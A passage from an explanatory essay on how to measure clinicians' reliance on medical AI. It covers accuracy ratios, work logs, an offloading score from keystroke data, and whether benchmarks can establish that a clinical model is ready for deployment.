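*s* = accuracy with tool / accuracy without, on cases where the AI is wrong

Suppose that where the AI is right, clinicians are correct 70% of the time without the tool and 82% with it. The tool has helped them correct 12 of every 30 mistakes, so *r* is 0.4. Where the AI is wrong, their accuracy is 60% without the tool and 45% with it, so *s* is 45/60, or 0.75. Clinicians don't have to write down a first answer, which would make them more attached to it. But estimating *s* precisely takes many cases. With 2,000 cases per group and an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, each group has only 100 cases for estimating *s*, and the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points.

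Using AI may also change how clinicians in the comparison group perform without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who use AI on some days may do worse than usual on the others, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit in a trial. In Kenya, comparison clinicians who had learned from earlier alerts could have made the benefit look smaller. Randomised trials are also rare. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials.

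Work logs are easier to collect, because the software already records them. *KnowBench* (2026), a paper from a company that sells clinical AI, compares the AI's drafts with the versions clinicians signed. Across more than a million patient encounters, it reports a 97.99% reduction in documentation effort. This figure is closer to a measure of adherence than of appropriate reliance, because the text stays unchanged both when a clinician checks a perfect draft and when a clinician signs a faulty one without reading it.

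Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, use logs of keystrokes and screenshots to estimate how much of the work a person hands over. A language model reconstructs the steps that an average person would have taken without AI, and the score is the share of steps saved:

Offloading score = (steps without AI − steps with AI) / steps without AI

Padmakumar and colleagues gave 40 programmers either one hour or four hours for a task, expecting those with less time to rely on AI more. They scored reliance as the share of steps saved, so someone who finished a ten-step job in six steps would score 0.4. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group, a statistically significant difference. A simpler measure, the share of AI-written code that programmers kept, was also higher in the one-hour group (15.2% against 5.2%). That difference was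 not statistically significant, but it might have been with a larger sample.

The offloading score does not record whether the AI was right, so it can't give *r* or *s* either. It is useful for tasks with no single piece of advice to accept or reject. Padmakumar and colleagues also tested how well the programmers understood their finished code. Programmers with higher scores generally understood less, except for a group who had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

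Logs are more informative when a person enters a decision before the advice appears, as with AI Consult, because they contain both the first answer and the final one. An expert still has to judge which answer was right.

### Benchmarks as a filter

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* (ICML 2026) that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify deploying them. They note that some models with top scores have done badly at related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped. They call for more prospective studies and for policies that reward such studies.

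The claim in the title of *Position* is hard to dispute, since a benchmark measures neither *r* nor *s*. The paper's abstract on the conference's website makes a different claim, that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness". The evidence for this claim is more mixed. People answered more questions correctly with GPT-4o than with a weaker model, as the offline scores implied, and in the meta-analysis people gained more from an AI that outperformed them.

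The main argument for using benchmarks as a filter is cost. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients and did not establish whether the tool prevented treatment failures, and no clinic could run a trial like that for every new model. Filtering can also be logically sound, because the gain in accuracy can never exceed *A*. If a test that includes clinicians' unaided answers shows that the AI corrects almost none of their mistakes, the hospital can reject the AI as a way to improve accuracy without studying reliance.

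But a strict filter would discard some useful tools. The first Epic model ranked patients poorly, yet patients in the Ohio trial got antibiotics sooner with its warnings. The model may have helped by speeding up work that staff would have done anyway, and *A* does not include that benefit.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) similarly object, in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, that studies of reliance usually assume the AI and the clinician answer the same question and the clinician either accepts or rejects the AI's answer. In practice, a clinician may follow part of a recommendation, as most did with the red alerts in Kenya. A wrong diagnosis from the AI may also lead her to order a test that turns out to help the patient, and she may use the AI's explanation when talking to the patient rather than to make the decision. Findings about an AI that gives second opinions may not apply to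 one that raises alerts.

The objection is strongest for tools that draft text, find information or suggest several actions at once, for which *r* and *s* have no clear meaning. It is weaker for decisions such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram. Sivaraman and colleagues propose making the studies more realistic and adding measures of what clinicians are trying to achieve, without abandoning measures of reliance. Measuring only patients' outcomes would not be enough, because a tool that nobody opened and one whose good and bad advice cancelled out would both show no effect, and the hospital would not know which problem to fix.
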